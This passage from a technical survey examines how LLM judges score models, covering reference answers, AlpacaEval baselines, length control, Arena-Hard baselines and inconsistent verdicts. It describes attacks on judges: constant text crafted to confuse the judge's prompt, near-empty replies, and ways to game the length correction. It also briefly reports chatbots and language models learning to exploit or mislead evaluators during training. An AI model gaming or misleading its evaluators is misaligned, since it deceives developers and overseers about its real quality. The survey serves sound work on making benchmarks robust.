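$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{c-i}{N-i}.$$

If a picture has 20 facts and the reference mentions 5 of them at random, the chance that a caption includes all 5 is 1.6% for a caption with 10 correct facts, 19% for one with 15, and 100% for one with all 20. The reward therefore keeps rising well after the caption contains more correct facts than the reference. Real captions don't mention facts at random, but the method worked in practice. On CapMAS, a captioning benchmark, an eight-billion-parameter model improved from 77.9 to 81.5 with references from an off-the-shelf captioner. A second run with references from the improved model reached 83.5, while GPT-5.4 scored 81.4.

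The picture makes this possible, and an essay or a peer review has no equivalent. Developers can also reward a policy for beating the reference instead of resembling it, as *Echo-N1* (2025) does.

### Judges that see a reference answer

An ordinary language-model judge can read a reference answer and still prefer an output that differs from it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested this with a prompt called RefEval. The judge sees an instruction, two outputs and a reference, and uses the reference to check facts and see what a successful answer looks like. With a second prompt, RefMatch, the judge decides only which output is more similar to the reference, using the instruction to determine which similarities matter.

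The researchers measured agreement with human preferences on five datasets, with GPT-4o writing the references.

| Prompt | Average of 11 open models | GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 73.7% | 86.8% |
| RefMatch | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| RefEval | 79.1% | 87.6% |

Weaker judges did better by matching answers to the reference than by relying on their own judgment. GPT-4o did worse that way, even though it had written the references. RefEval also helped weak judges most. Mistral-7B improved from 61.2% to 69.6%, while Llama-3.1-70B improved only from 85.6% to 85.9%.

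RefEval's prompt discourages content that goes beyond the reference, so an output that adds something useful may still lose.

References from weaker models helped less than the paper's text suggests. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, using answers from Mistral-Nemo-12B and Tulu-2-7B as references gave accuracies of 85.0% and 83.4%. The text compares these with 80.3% for no reference, but the results table gives 83.2% for the same judge and datasets. The 80.3% appears elsewhere as this judge's score on one especially hard dataset. Using the table's figure, the gains are 1.8 and 0.2 points, and the second is too small to be meaningful. Qwen-2.5-7B, a weaker judge, gained more on average. Its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 72.6% with Mistral-Nemo's answers and to 73.1% with Tulu's.

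### When the reference is wrong

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave judges deliberately false references. Each judge saw a factual question, a reference answer and one candidate answer, and had to say whether the candidate was correct according to the reference. The researchers then replaced the reference with a wrong answer, either one of the same type from another question or a plausible one written by GPT-5. They counted a verdict as accurate if it followed the supplied reference, even when it was false.

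The table shows accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, with references taken from other questions.

| Judge | Original reference | False reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges most often failed by rejecting a candidate that matched the false reference. Their own knowledge seems to be the cause. The drop almost disappeared when the researchers used a wrong answer the judge itself would have given as the false reference. It was also smaller for facts that change quickly, which a judge is likely to be less certain about. Firmer instructions to follow the reference reduced GPT-4o's drop on SciQ from 48.7 points to 34.1, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

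These results are compatible with the gains from weak references, partly because the two studies measured accuracy differently. Shi and colleagues measured agreement with people's preferences, so a judge gained nothing by following a bad reference. Lee and colleagues measured how often judges followed the reference, so a judge lost accuracy by rejecting a false one. The references also differed, since a weaker model's answer is often right or at least partly useful, whereas every swapped answer was wrong and contradicted the answer the judge would otherwise have treated as correct.

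A judge that weighs the reference against its own estimate of the answer would produce both results. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and the reference comes from a model that is right 70% of the time. If the judge gives A a 60% probability and the reference gives B, the probability of A should fall to 39%, and the judge should switch to B. If the judge starts at 99%, the probability should fall only to 98%, and the judge should still choose A. A weak reference therefore helps on questions where the judge is unsure and does little harm where it is confident.

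GPT-5, by contrast, treated the reference as the definition of a correct answer, as the instructions required, so its accuracy fell by at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets. This is the right behaviour when the reference is newer than the judge's knowledge, but it also means that a mistake in the reference leads to a wrong score.

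## AlpacaEval's changing baseline and the constant-output test

AlpacaEval's judge chooses between the tested model's output and a fixed baseline's, without a reference answer. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere released the benchmark in 2023 as a cheap substitute for human raters. A run costs less than $10 and takes under three minutes. A high place on the leaderboard soon became good publicity for a new chatbot.

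The benchmark has 805 instructions from five datasets. The tested model answers each one, and the software pairs every answer with the baseline's stored answer to the same instruction. The judge receives the two answers in random order so that position bias averages out. The score is the tested model's win rate over all the instructions.

AlpacaEval's developers checked the judge's verdicts against those of paid human annotators. They point out that this check doesn't show whether a win rate against a reference model is a good way to evaluate models.

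### From text-davinci-003 to GPT-4 Turbo

The first version of AlpacaEval used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, as the baseline. The baseline was mid-strength at the time, with five models above it and three below on the short version of the leaderboard. It also separated models well. In the developers' tests, 150 instructions were enough to tell apart 74 of 78 pairs of models. But GPT-4 already won 95.3% of its comparisons against the baseline, so a better model could score at most 4.7 points higher.

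On 3 January 2024 the developers made GPT-4 Turbo the baseline because they wanted a harder benchmark that better reflected the state of the art. GPT-4's win rate dropped from 95.3% to 23.6%, and that of Alpaca 7B, a small Stanford model, from 26.5% to 2.6%, though neither model had got worse.

Win rates then bunched together at the bottom of the leaderboard instead of the top. In March 2024 the five lowest-ranked models had win rates between 1.8% and 3.5%, which left little room to tell them apart. The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, was the strongest model on the leaderboard, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues later found that very strong or very weak baselines rank models less well.

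Under the Bradley-Terry model, a new baseline should shift every model's score by the same amount. A win rate $p$ corresponds to a score of $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ relative to the baseline. On this scale, GPT-4 fell by 4.2 when the baseline changed and Alpaca 7B fell by 2.6, so the gap between them shrank from 4.0 to 2.4.

The new baseline may not be the reason, because the developers also changed the judge on the same day. They replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, as well as the baseline, and gave it a new prompt. They also began calculating the win rate by averaging the judge's probabilities instead of counting its verdicts. If the judge gives a hopeless output a 2% chance of winning instead of zero, Alpaca 7B's score can't fall much further.

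*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison because it keeps the judge fixed. It ran AlpacaEval with GPT-4o as the judge and two baselines, GPT-4o itself and GPT-4-0613, a June 2023 version of GPT-4. It tested Llama 3.1 70B and eleven versions of Llama 3.1 8B, most of them produced by different training methods. The table gives raw win rates for five of these twelve models and the shift on the Bradley-Terry scale calculated from those rates.

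| Model | Against GPT-4o | Against GPT-4-0613 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, best trained version | 48.3% | 74.6% | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.9% | 67.6% | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with DPO | 37.6% | 54.1% | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 35.5% | 62.2% | 1.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weakest trained version | 24.0% | 49.9% | 1.15 |

For ten of the twelve models the shift was between 1.0 and 1.15, so changing the baseline mostly had the effect the Bradley-Terry model predicts. The DPO version is the main exception. It ranked seventh against GPT-4o and eleventh against GPT-4-0613, below the original model it was meant to improve. The shift varied more for the eight Mistral models in the same study, from 1.0 to 1.7. Some of that variation is noise, since several of them won only about 5% of their comparisons with GPT-4o.

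### Length-controlled win rates

In AlpacaEval's human data, a rule that always picks the longer output agreed with the majority of annotators 62.2% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the original GPT-4 judge and 65.7% for a single annotator. Developers could therefore raise their models' leaderboard rankings by making them produce longer outputs.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the tested model's outputs were as long as the baseline's. They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. For tested model $m$, baseline $b$ and instruction $x$, it predicts that $m$ wins with probability

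$$\sigma\left(\theta_m-\theta_b \;+\; \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) \;+\; (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right).$$

The first term, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the difference in general strength between the two models. The second depends on the lengths of the two outputs, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and on $s$, the standard deviation of the difference between them. Because tanh levels off, the first few hundred extra characters matter more than the next few hundred. In the third term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction, and the $\psi$ coefficients let difficulty affect the two models differently.

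To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions. Suppose for some instruction the first and third terms add to −0.5, $\phi_{m,b}$ is 1, and the tested model's output is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76, and the model has a 57% chance of winning. Setting the length term to zero lowers that chance to 38%.

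The baseline still scores 50% against itself because the strengths and difficulty coefficients cancel and the lengths are equal, which leaves $\sigma(0)=0.5$. Swapping the two models reverses the sign of every term, so the two win rates add up to 100%. Simpler corrections, such as dividing the win rate by length, generally lose these properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, from all the models together, and then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change existing leaderboard scores. The fitted coefficients also predict how any two models would fare against each other, and therefore how the leaderboard would look with another baseline. That prediction assumes that one scale fits every pair of models, which the results of Tsai and colleagues only partly support.

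To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues asked models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw: wordy | Raw: standard | Raw: brief | Controlled: wordy | Controlled: standard | Controlled: brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 64.3% | 50.0% | 22.9% | 51.6% | 50.0% | 41.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6% | 18.3% | 13.7% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 23.0% |
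| GPT-4-0613 | 23.2% | 15.8% | 9.4% | 33.8% | 30.2% | 21.6% |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4% | 15.7% | 9.2% | 30.3% | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 5.9% | 4.5% |

A one-line change to the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw score against its own standard outputs across a range of 41 points. Length control cut that range to 10 points. The scores of GPT-4-0613 and Claude 2.1 still moved by about 12 points, though some of that may be justified, since a very brief answer can leave out something useful.

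Length control raised GPT-4's score from 23.6% to 38.1% because its outputs were shorter than the baseline's, averaging 1,365 characters compared with 2,049. It lowered the scores of several open models that wrote more than the baseline. Dubois and colleagues think those models may have been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer outputs.

The rankings also moved closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people give two anonymous models the same prompt and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the increase was not quite significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.07). LMSYS (2024), the group behind Chatbot Arena, found a correlation of 0.91 on 20 leading models, compared with 0.94 for its own benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto. A lower correlation is expected for leading models because they are closer together.

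The length correction can also be gamed. A developer could cut a model's bad outputs to a few characters and leave the good ones intact. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would do well at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. They now penalise large length coefficients, which lowers the length-controlled win rate to 12.2%.

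Length control is also less reliable when nearly all of a model's outputs are much longer than the baseline's, because the regression is then fitted on few pairs of near-equal length. One of the Mistral models that Tsai and colleagues trained went from 1,375 characters per answer to 7,506, while its length-controlled score against GPT-4o rose from 6.8% to 18.4%. They caution that nobody has validated the correction for answers this long.

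Against GPT-4-0613, their DPO version of Llama had a raw score 8 points below the original model's and a controlled score 17 points above it, although the two models' answers had almost the same average length. The regression therefore can't have been correcting only for length.

### A model that ignores the question

A constant-output model returns the same text for every instruction. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted several such models to AlpacaEval. A human judge would never prefer their output to a real answer, so the correct win rate is zero.

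Text consisting only of self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then wrote text meant to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. They wrote it without using the benchmark's instructions, so it couldn't contain answers to any of them.

| Benchmark | Constant-output model | Best genuine model |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
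| Arena-Hard-Auto | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (grades from 1 to 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The AlpacaEval figures in the last column are for the best verified entry, where "verified" means that AlpacaEval's maintainers ran the model themselves. The best unverified entry scored 78.5% with length control, 8 points below the constant output. Length control added almost 10 points to the constant-output model's score because its text was short.

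A different baseline would probably not have helped. Arena-Hard-Auto compares models with GPT-4-0314, an earlier version of GPT-4, and the constant output did about as well there. MT-Bench has no baseline, since its judge grades each output alone. All three benchmarks used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and the fault was in how that judge processed its input.

A more capable judge isn't necessarily harder to mislead. The first version of the text scored 76.8% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, but only 0.4% with Llama 3 70B and 2.9% with Llama 3 8B. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the Llama models were harder to mislead because they were worse at following instructions. Text tailored to the Llama judges reached 95% with both, so they had resisted only that particular text.

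The constant-output model would make a poor baseline because any working chatbot should beat it on nearly every instruction, which would saturate the benchmark. It is much more useful as the model being tested, because its correct score is known in advance. If it scores 86.5%, the whole score is error. An ordinary model's true win rate is unknown without human judgments, so an inflated score looks the same as a deserved one.

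The constant-output test also catches a fault that correlation with human rankings misses. AlpacaEval's 0.98 correlation was measured on models meant to answer the prompts. Dialogue metrics similarly agreed with human ratings until Deriu and colleagues trained a chatbot to exploit them. The chatbot often learned to give one fixed reply, which nobody had designed. Language models can also learn to mislead a judge during training.

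Passing the test proves much less than failing it. If a constant output wins none of 805 comparisons, an evaluator can be 95% confident that it would win less than about 0.4% of similar ones, but this bound applies only to the text tested. The same judge that rejected self-praise later accepted the confusing text. Zero is also the correct score only if the instructions need different answers, and a fixed refusal may be a good reply to harmful requests.

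### Defences since 2024

Zheng and colleagues tried two defences, and neither worked. The first was to keep the judge's prompt secret and publish only reworded versions. With Llama 3 8B as the judge, text prepared on the reworded versions still scored 92.1% on the real prompt. The second was a filter that rejects outputs to which a small language model assigns low probability. When the filter was loose enough to accept all of the baseline's outputs, it also accepted the text that had scored 76.8%.

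Training the judge looks more promising. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested judges with near-empty replies, such as a lone punctuation mark. GPT-4o wrongly accepted up to 35% of these, and some large open models accepted another near-empty reply 60% to 90% of the time. Judges that the researchers had trained to reject such replies were the most resistant. The result covers only near-empty replies, which are a simpler problem than text designed around a judge's prompt.

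*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) attacked judges more systematically and found them still vulnerable, including one on Alibaba's commercial platform. How well a judge resisted the attacks depended heavily on the wording of its prompt. An evaluator who changes the judge or its prompt should therefore repeat the constant-output test, which costs no more than evaluating any other model.

The problem seems to remain on AlpacaEval's public leaderboard. According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a page in a software company's glossary, the constant-output entry ranks first in the leaderboard data.

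### AlpacaEval in 2026

Researchers still use AlpacaEval, especially to compare ways of training on preferences. For example, *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) uses the length-controlled win rate as its main metric. But many researchers have replaced the baseline, the judge or both, so two scores with the same name may measure different things.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) keeps the 805 instructions but compares each trained model with the same model before training. This measures how much the training helped, but each family of models faces a different opponent. A model that beats a poor starting point 80% of the time may be worse than one that beats a good starting point 60% of the time. The toolkit documented in EvalScope's *alpaca eval* keeps GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge but doesn't support length control.

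| Version | Baseline | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, 2023 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | Raw |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw and controlled |
| EvalScope | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Raw |
| Tsai and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4-0613 | GPT-4o | Raw and controlled |
| *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* | The model before training | GPT-4.1-mini | Raw |

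Changing the judge can move a score as much as changing the baseline. Dubois and colleagues scored five models with three different judges, and all three ranked the models in the same order. But Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as the judge, 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo, and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself.

*Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) applies the length correction to translations and finds that it changes the win rate by only 1 or 2 points, compared with more than 14 for GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. The small change makes sense because the source text largely determines how long a translation should be.

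*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, admits in a half-joking appendix that its developers don't love the style of the models that score well on AlpacaEval, but keep using the benchmark because a smaller laboratory needs the attention a high score brings. They replaced the judge with GPT-4.1, which cut the cost by about 90%. In one experiment, preference training raised the AlpacaEval score from 29.8 to 45.4, while the average of eight other benchmarks rose only from 52.6 to 55.4. Preference training is supposed to improve chat more than exam performance, so the difference doesn't prove a style effect, but a developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have greatly overestimated the overall improvement.

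## Twenty-two baselines compared on Arena-Hard

Arena-Hard works like AlpacaEval but uses harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built the first version from 200,000 prompts that people typed into Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics, and GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and a need for technical accuracy. They dropped prompts with fewer than six of these qualities, as well as topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five, then took two prompts from each of 250 topics.

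Hard prompts separate models better, probably because most chatbots can answer easy ones well. Li and colleagues compared 20 leading models and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. These made up 87% of pairs on Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, compared with 83% on length-controlled AlpacaEval and 23% on MT-Bench.

The judge compares each output with the baseline's in both orders and gives one of five verdicts, from a strong preference for one output to a strong preference for the other. The baseline was GPT-4-0314, which Li and colleagues described as strong, but stronger models soon followed. In Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto*, a table of results for 72 models, the ten best each average between 0.67 and 0.79 against GPT-4-0314 on a scale from 0 to 1.

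Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts on subjects such as software engineering, maths and logic puzzles. The version that the developer bzantium (2026) wrote for NVIDIA's NeMo Skills software uses o3-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, as both the judge and the baseline for all 750 prompts. If o3-mini favours its own writing, every tested model scores lower than it should.

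### Each model in turn as the baseline

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used each of 22 models as the baseline for the other 21 on Arena-Hard-v2.0, with five open-weight judges. Each judge also compared every pair of models directly, for 866,250 comparisons in all. The researchers could then check how closely each baseline's ranking matched the same judge's all-pairs ranking.

The measure was Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With 22 models there are 231 pairs. When DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength Google model, with a tau of 0.957 and 5 pairs in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the pool, with a tau of 0.818 and 21 pairs in the wrong order.

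They also compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's, which comes from people's votes.

| Judge | Best baseline, tau with all-pairs | o3, tau with all-pairs | Average baseline, tau with people | o3, tau with people | All-pairs ranking, tau with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.957 | 0.818 | 0.480 | 0.324 | 0.495 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.948 | 0.662 | 0.510 | 0.305 | 0.514 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.957 | 0.766 | 0.413 | 0.200 | 0.419 |
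| Qwen3 235B | 0.965 | 0.801 | 0.415 | 0.295 | 0.429 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.965 | 0.818 | 0.343 | 0.257 | 0.333 |

For all five judges, o3 was the worst baseline on both measures. A baseline picked at random would have done better. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, its average tau against the all-pairs ranking would have been 0.90.

These figures come from the paper's full results for each baseline. Its headline figures come from a summary table with somewhat different best and worst values. The headline drops are up to 0.30 in agreement with people and 0.19 in agreement with the all-pairs ranking. In the full results the largest drops are 0.295 and 0.286, so the headline understates the drop in agreement with the all-pairs ranking.

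The evidence against weak baselines is less consistent. Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom of the pool, was the second-worst baseline with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge (0.827) but better than average with either GPT-OSS judge. The evidence is clearer on AlpacaEval, where Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the experiment with 11 models. Falcon 40B, an old and weak model, was the worst baseline there, with a tau of 0.600. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of model AlpacaEval itself uses, reached only 0.782, while two mid-strength models reached 0.964.

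An all-pairs ranking takes about ten times as many comparisons as a single baseline, yet it was hardly closer to people's ranking than the average baseline was. Using a single baseline therefore did little harm in general, although using o3 as the baseline did a lot. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the Qwen3 32B baseline gave a ranking closer to people's than the all-pairs ranking was (0.581 to 0.495), but this may be luck because there were 22 baselines to choose from.

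A high tau with the all-pairs ranking also shows only that a baseline reproduces the judge's own preferences with fewer comparisons. If the judge favours long answers, the all-pairs ranking will have the same bias. Tau with human rankings stayed around 0.5 even for the better judges, which means that people would order about three quarters of the pairs the same way.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of judge. They compare the gap between the best and worst of 22 baselines with the gap between the best and worst of five judges. This isn't quite fair, since more options usually produce a wider range, but the standard deviations support their conclusion. Agreement with people had a standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.07 across baselines, depending on the judge, and about 0.07 across judges.

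### Informativeness

To see why extreme baselines do badly, suppose the judge records only wins and losses, and a share $p$ of the tested models beats the baseline on some prompt. Pick two models at random. The chance that the first wins and the second loses is $p(1-p)$, and the chance of the reverse is the same, so the two get different verdicts with probability

$$2p(1-p).$$

This is the informativeness of the baseline on that prompt.

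| Share of models that beat the baseline | Pairs of models with different verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 2% |

A baseline close to random text would be in the last row, because almost any competent model beats it on almost every prompt. It would need about 25 times as many prompts as a mid-strength baseline to produce the same number of differing verdicts. The formula is symmetric, so a baseline that only 1% of the models beat is just as uninformative.

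The formula applies to each prompt separately, so an average win rate near 50% doesn't guarantee an informative baseline. A baseline that beats every model on the maths prompts and loses to every model on an equal number of writing prompts would have an average win rate of 50%, but no prompt would distinguish any model from any other.

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, informativeness ranged from 45.5% for o3 to 61.1% for o3-mini. It can exceed 50% for two reasons. In a small pool, an even split between wins and losses makes slightly more than half of the pairs differ. If 11 of 22 models win, 121 of 231 pairs differ, or 52.4%. More importantly, the judge can give five verdicts, so a narrow win and a clear win count as different. If all five verdicts were equally common, 80% of pairs would differ.

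The 45.5% figure therefore overstates how informative o3 is as a baseline. On roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, o3 beat every other model. If only wins and losses counted, those prompts would contribute nothing, and the remaining 250 could bring the total to 17% at most. Most of the informative verdicts seem to separate narrow losses to o3 from heavy ones, but that difference doesn't affect the rankings, which use only wins, ties and losses.

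More informative baselines tended to produce better rankings. Informativeness accounted for 59% of the variation in tau across the 22 baselines, or about 48% without o3, an outlier. But Gemma 3 27B gave the best ranking with an informativeness of only 57.8%, so informativeness is more useful for ruling out bad baselines than for picking the best one.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts it takes to show that one model is better than another when both face the same baseline. They used a sign test, which looks only at prompts where the two models get different verdicts and counts how often each gets the better one. If the better model comes out ahead on a share $q$ of those prompts, a one-sided 5% test with 80% power needs about

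$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 \times 0.5 + 0.842\sqrt{q(1-q)}}{q-0.5}\right)^2$$

informative prompts. Dividing by the baseline's informativeness gives the total.

| Better model's share of differing verdicts | Informative prompts needed | Total with the most informative baseline | Total with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |

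Arena-Hard-v2.0 has 750 prompts, so it can't reliably detect an edge of 55% to 45% with any of these baselines. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also uses the size of the difference between verdicts, helps a little. At an informativeness of 54%, it needs 930 prompts, while the sign test needs 1,143.

By the same formula, 750 prompts can detect an edge of about 56% with o3-mini as the baseline and 57% with o3. These figures are close, but o3's ranking had 21 pairs out of order and o3-mini's had 6. The formula probably understates o3's disadvantage because it counts verdicts that differ only in strength.

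Adding prompts helps most baselines. Don-Yehiya and colleagues drew random subsets of the prompts and found that with about 600, the ranking from an average baseline agreed with people nearly as well as the all-pairs ranking did. The ranking that used o3 as the baseline still agreed with people far less.

### Where mid-strength baselines help less

*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) offers weaker support for mid-strength baselines. It took 55,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena and rebuilt the ranking ten times, each time using only the votes that involved one particular model. The rebuilt rankings had a tau of 0.40 to 0.58 with the official ranking. Models were generally better baselines for opponents close to their own strength. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest tau overall, but it was the best baseline for ordering the top quarter of models.

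Some of the disagreement is sampling error. The ten baselines averaged about 4,900 votes each, spread over as many as 63 opponents, or roughly 80 votes per opponent. But GPT-4 Turbo had the most votes of the ten, so a lack of data can't explain why it came last.

The pattern mostly disappeared with a language-model judge. *The Progress Illusion* also reran AlpacaEval with 20 different baselines and 46 tested models. Baselines from the top three quarters of the Chatbot Arena ranking had nearly the same average tau with people's ranking (0.74 to 0.75), and those from the bottom quarter averaged 0.71. Even ChatGLM2-6B, which wins under 3% of its comparisons with AlpacaEval's usual baseline, reached 0.67. Weak baselines were also the best at ordering models within a single quarter. *The Progress Illusion* found no clear rule for choosing a baseline.

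The baseline may have mattered so little because the tested models ranged from very weak to very strong, which made most pairs easy to order. Close pairs were hard to order with every baseline. For pairs within two points of each other on length-controlled AlpacaEval, about the size of improvement that papers typically report, the tau with people's ranking fell from 0.87 to 0.20. Any metric does worse on close pairs, but 0.20 is low enough that a two-point gain means little. None of the four groups of baselines averaged above 0.14 on such pairs.

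Averaging over several baselines may help. WildBench, another benchmark with a language-model judge, compares each model with three baselines of different strengths. On close pairs, its combined score had a tau of 0.46, while the tau with any single baseline was zero or lower. However, WildBench makes three times as many comparisons as it would with one baseline. When *The Progress Illusion* divided AlpacaEval's usual number of comparisons among several baselines, the results didn't consistently improve.

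A baseline's strength also depends on the task. For *Language Model Council* (2024), Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues had 20 language models give advice on 100 personal dilemmas and judge one another's answers. They first tried GPT-4-0613 as the baseline on 5% of the data, but the other models beat it so often that the best ones were hard to tell apart. GPT-4-0613 ranked fifth of the 20 by the Chatbot Arena scores listed in the paper, but 18th in the study's final ranking. Zhao and colleagues attribute its losses to its short answers, which averaged 173 words when the prompt suggested a limit of 250.

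Zhao and colleagues switched to Qwen-1.5-32B, which had ranked in the middle of the trial, and the models' scores separated much better. But Qwen-1.5-110B, a larger model from the same family, won the full evaluation, ahead of GPT-4o, although it ranked only 20th on Chatbot Arena. They suspect a "successor bias", in which a model scores higher when the baseline is a smaller model from its own family. For instance, if the two models write in a similar style, more of the verdicts may depend on content, where the larger model is better. They didn't repeat the full evaluation with another baseline, so they couldn't tell whether the bias was real.

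### Intransitive judgments

Ranking models through a single baseline assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested this assumption with 20 models on AlpacaEval's prompts. In groups of three models, they counted the prompts on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

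With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% of prompts when the three models were far apart in quality and 8.5% when they were close. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23% of prompts, whether the models were close or far apart. Position bias was a large part of the problem. Swapping the order of the answers changed at least one of GPT-3.5 Turbo's three preferences on more than 96% of prompts.

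GPT-4 Turbo's judgments sometimes contradicted each other even when the order of the answers made no difference. Xu, Ruis and colleagues suggest that the model used different criteria for different pairs. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the contradictions, and allowing ties increased both. A checklist helped slightly.

The contradictions largely cancelled out over the whole benchmark. When the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged over all the prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 models. Some win rates still didn't fit a single scale. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate, but it won 72% of the time.

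The researchers then ranked the models 20 times, using each model as the baseline once. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and on average two rankings placed 61% of the models in the same positions. These figures make the rankings look less consistent than they are, because a swap between neighbours changes both positions, and models of nearly equal strength will sometimes swap by chance. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment, the ranking from a single baseline ordered about 95% of pairs the same way as the all-pairs ranking, on average.

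A benchmark with one baseline can't detect intransitivity. Zhao and colleagues point out that Bradley-Terry scores fitted to such data always imply consistent win rates between the tested models, and no comparison in the data could contradict those win rates.

As a remedy, Xu, Ruis and colleagues propose a tournament that compares every model with every other and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. With length control, the tournament raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.821 to 0.863. For 20 models, that means 13 of 190 pairs were in the wrong order instead of 17, which is a small gain given how many more comparisons the tournament needs.

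They also propose a shorter tournament that places a new model by something like a binary search. After each match, the new model faces an opponent close to its current estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20 models, the new model plays about five opponents instead of 19, and the rankings agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as those from the full tournament.

More recent judges still contradict themselves, especially when the answers are close in quality. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions, taking all 15 pairs in both orders, for 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version the answers came from six models of very different strength, and in the hard version they all came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study counted the pairs whose two verdicts disagreed, and the fewest verdicts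 that would have to change to give a consistent ranking. It also tested 20 graduate-level researchers on 50 of the questions.

| Judge | Inconsistent pairs, easy | Inconsistent pairs, hard | Verdicts to change, easy | Verdicts to change, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% | 2.24 | 6.52 |

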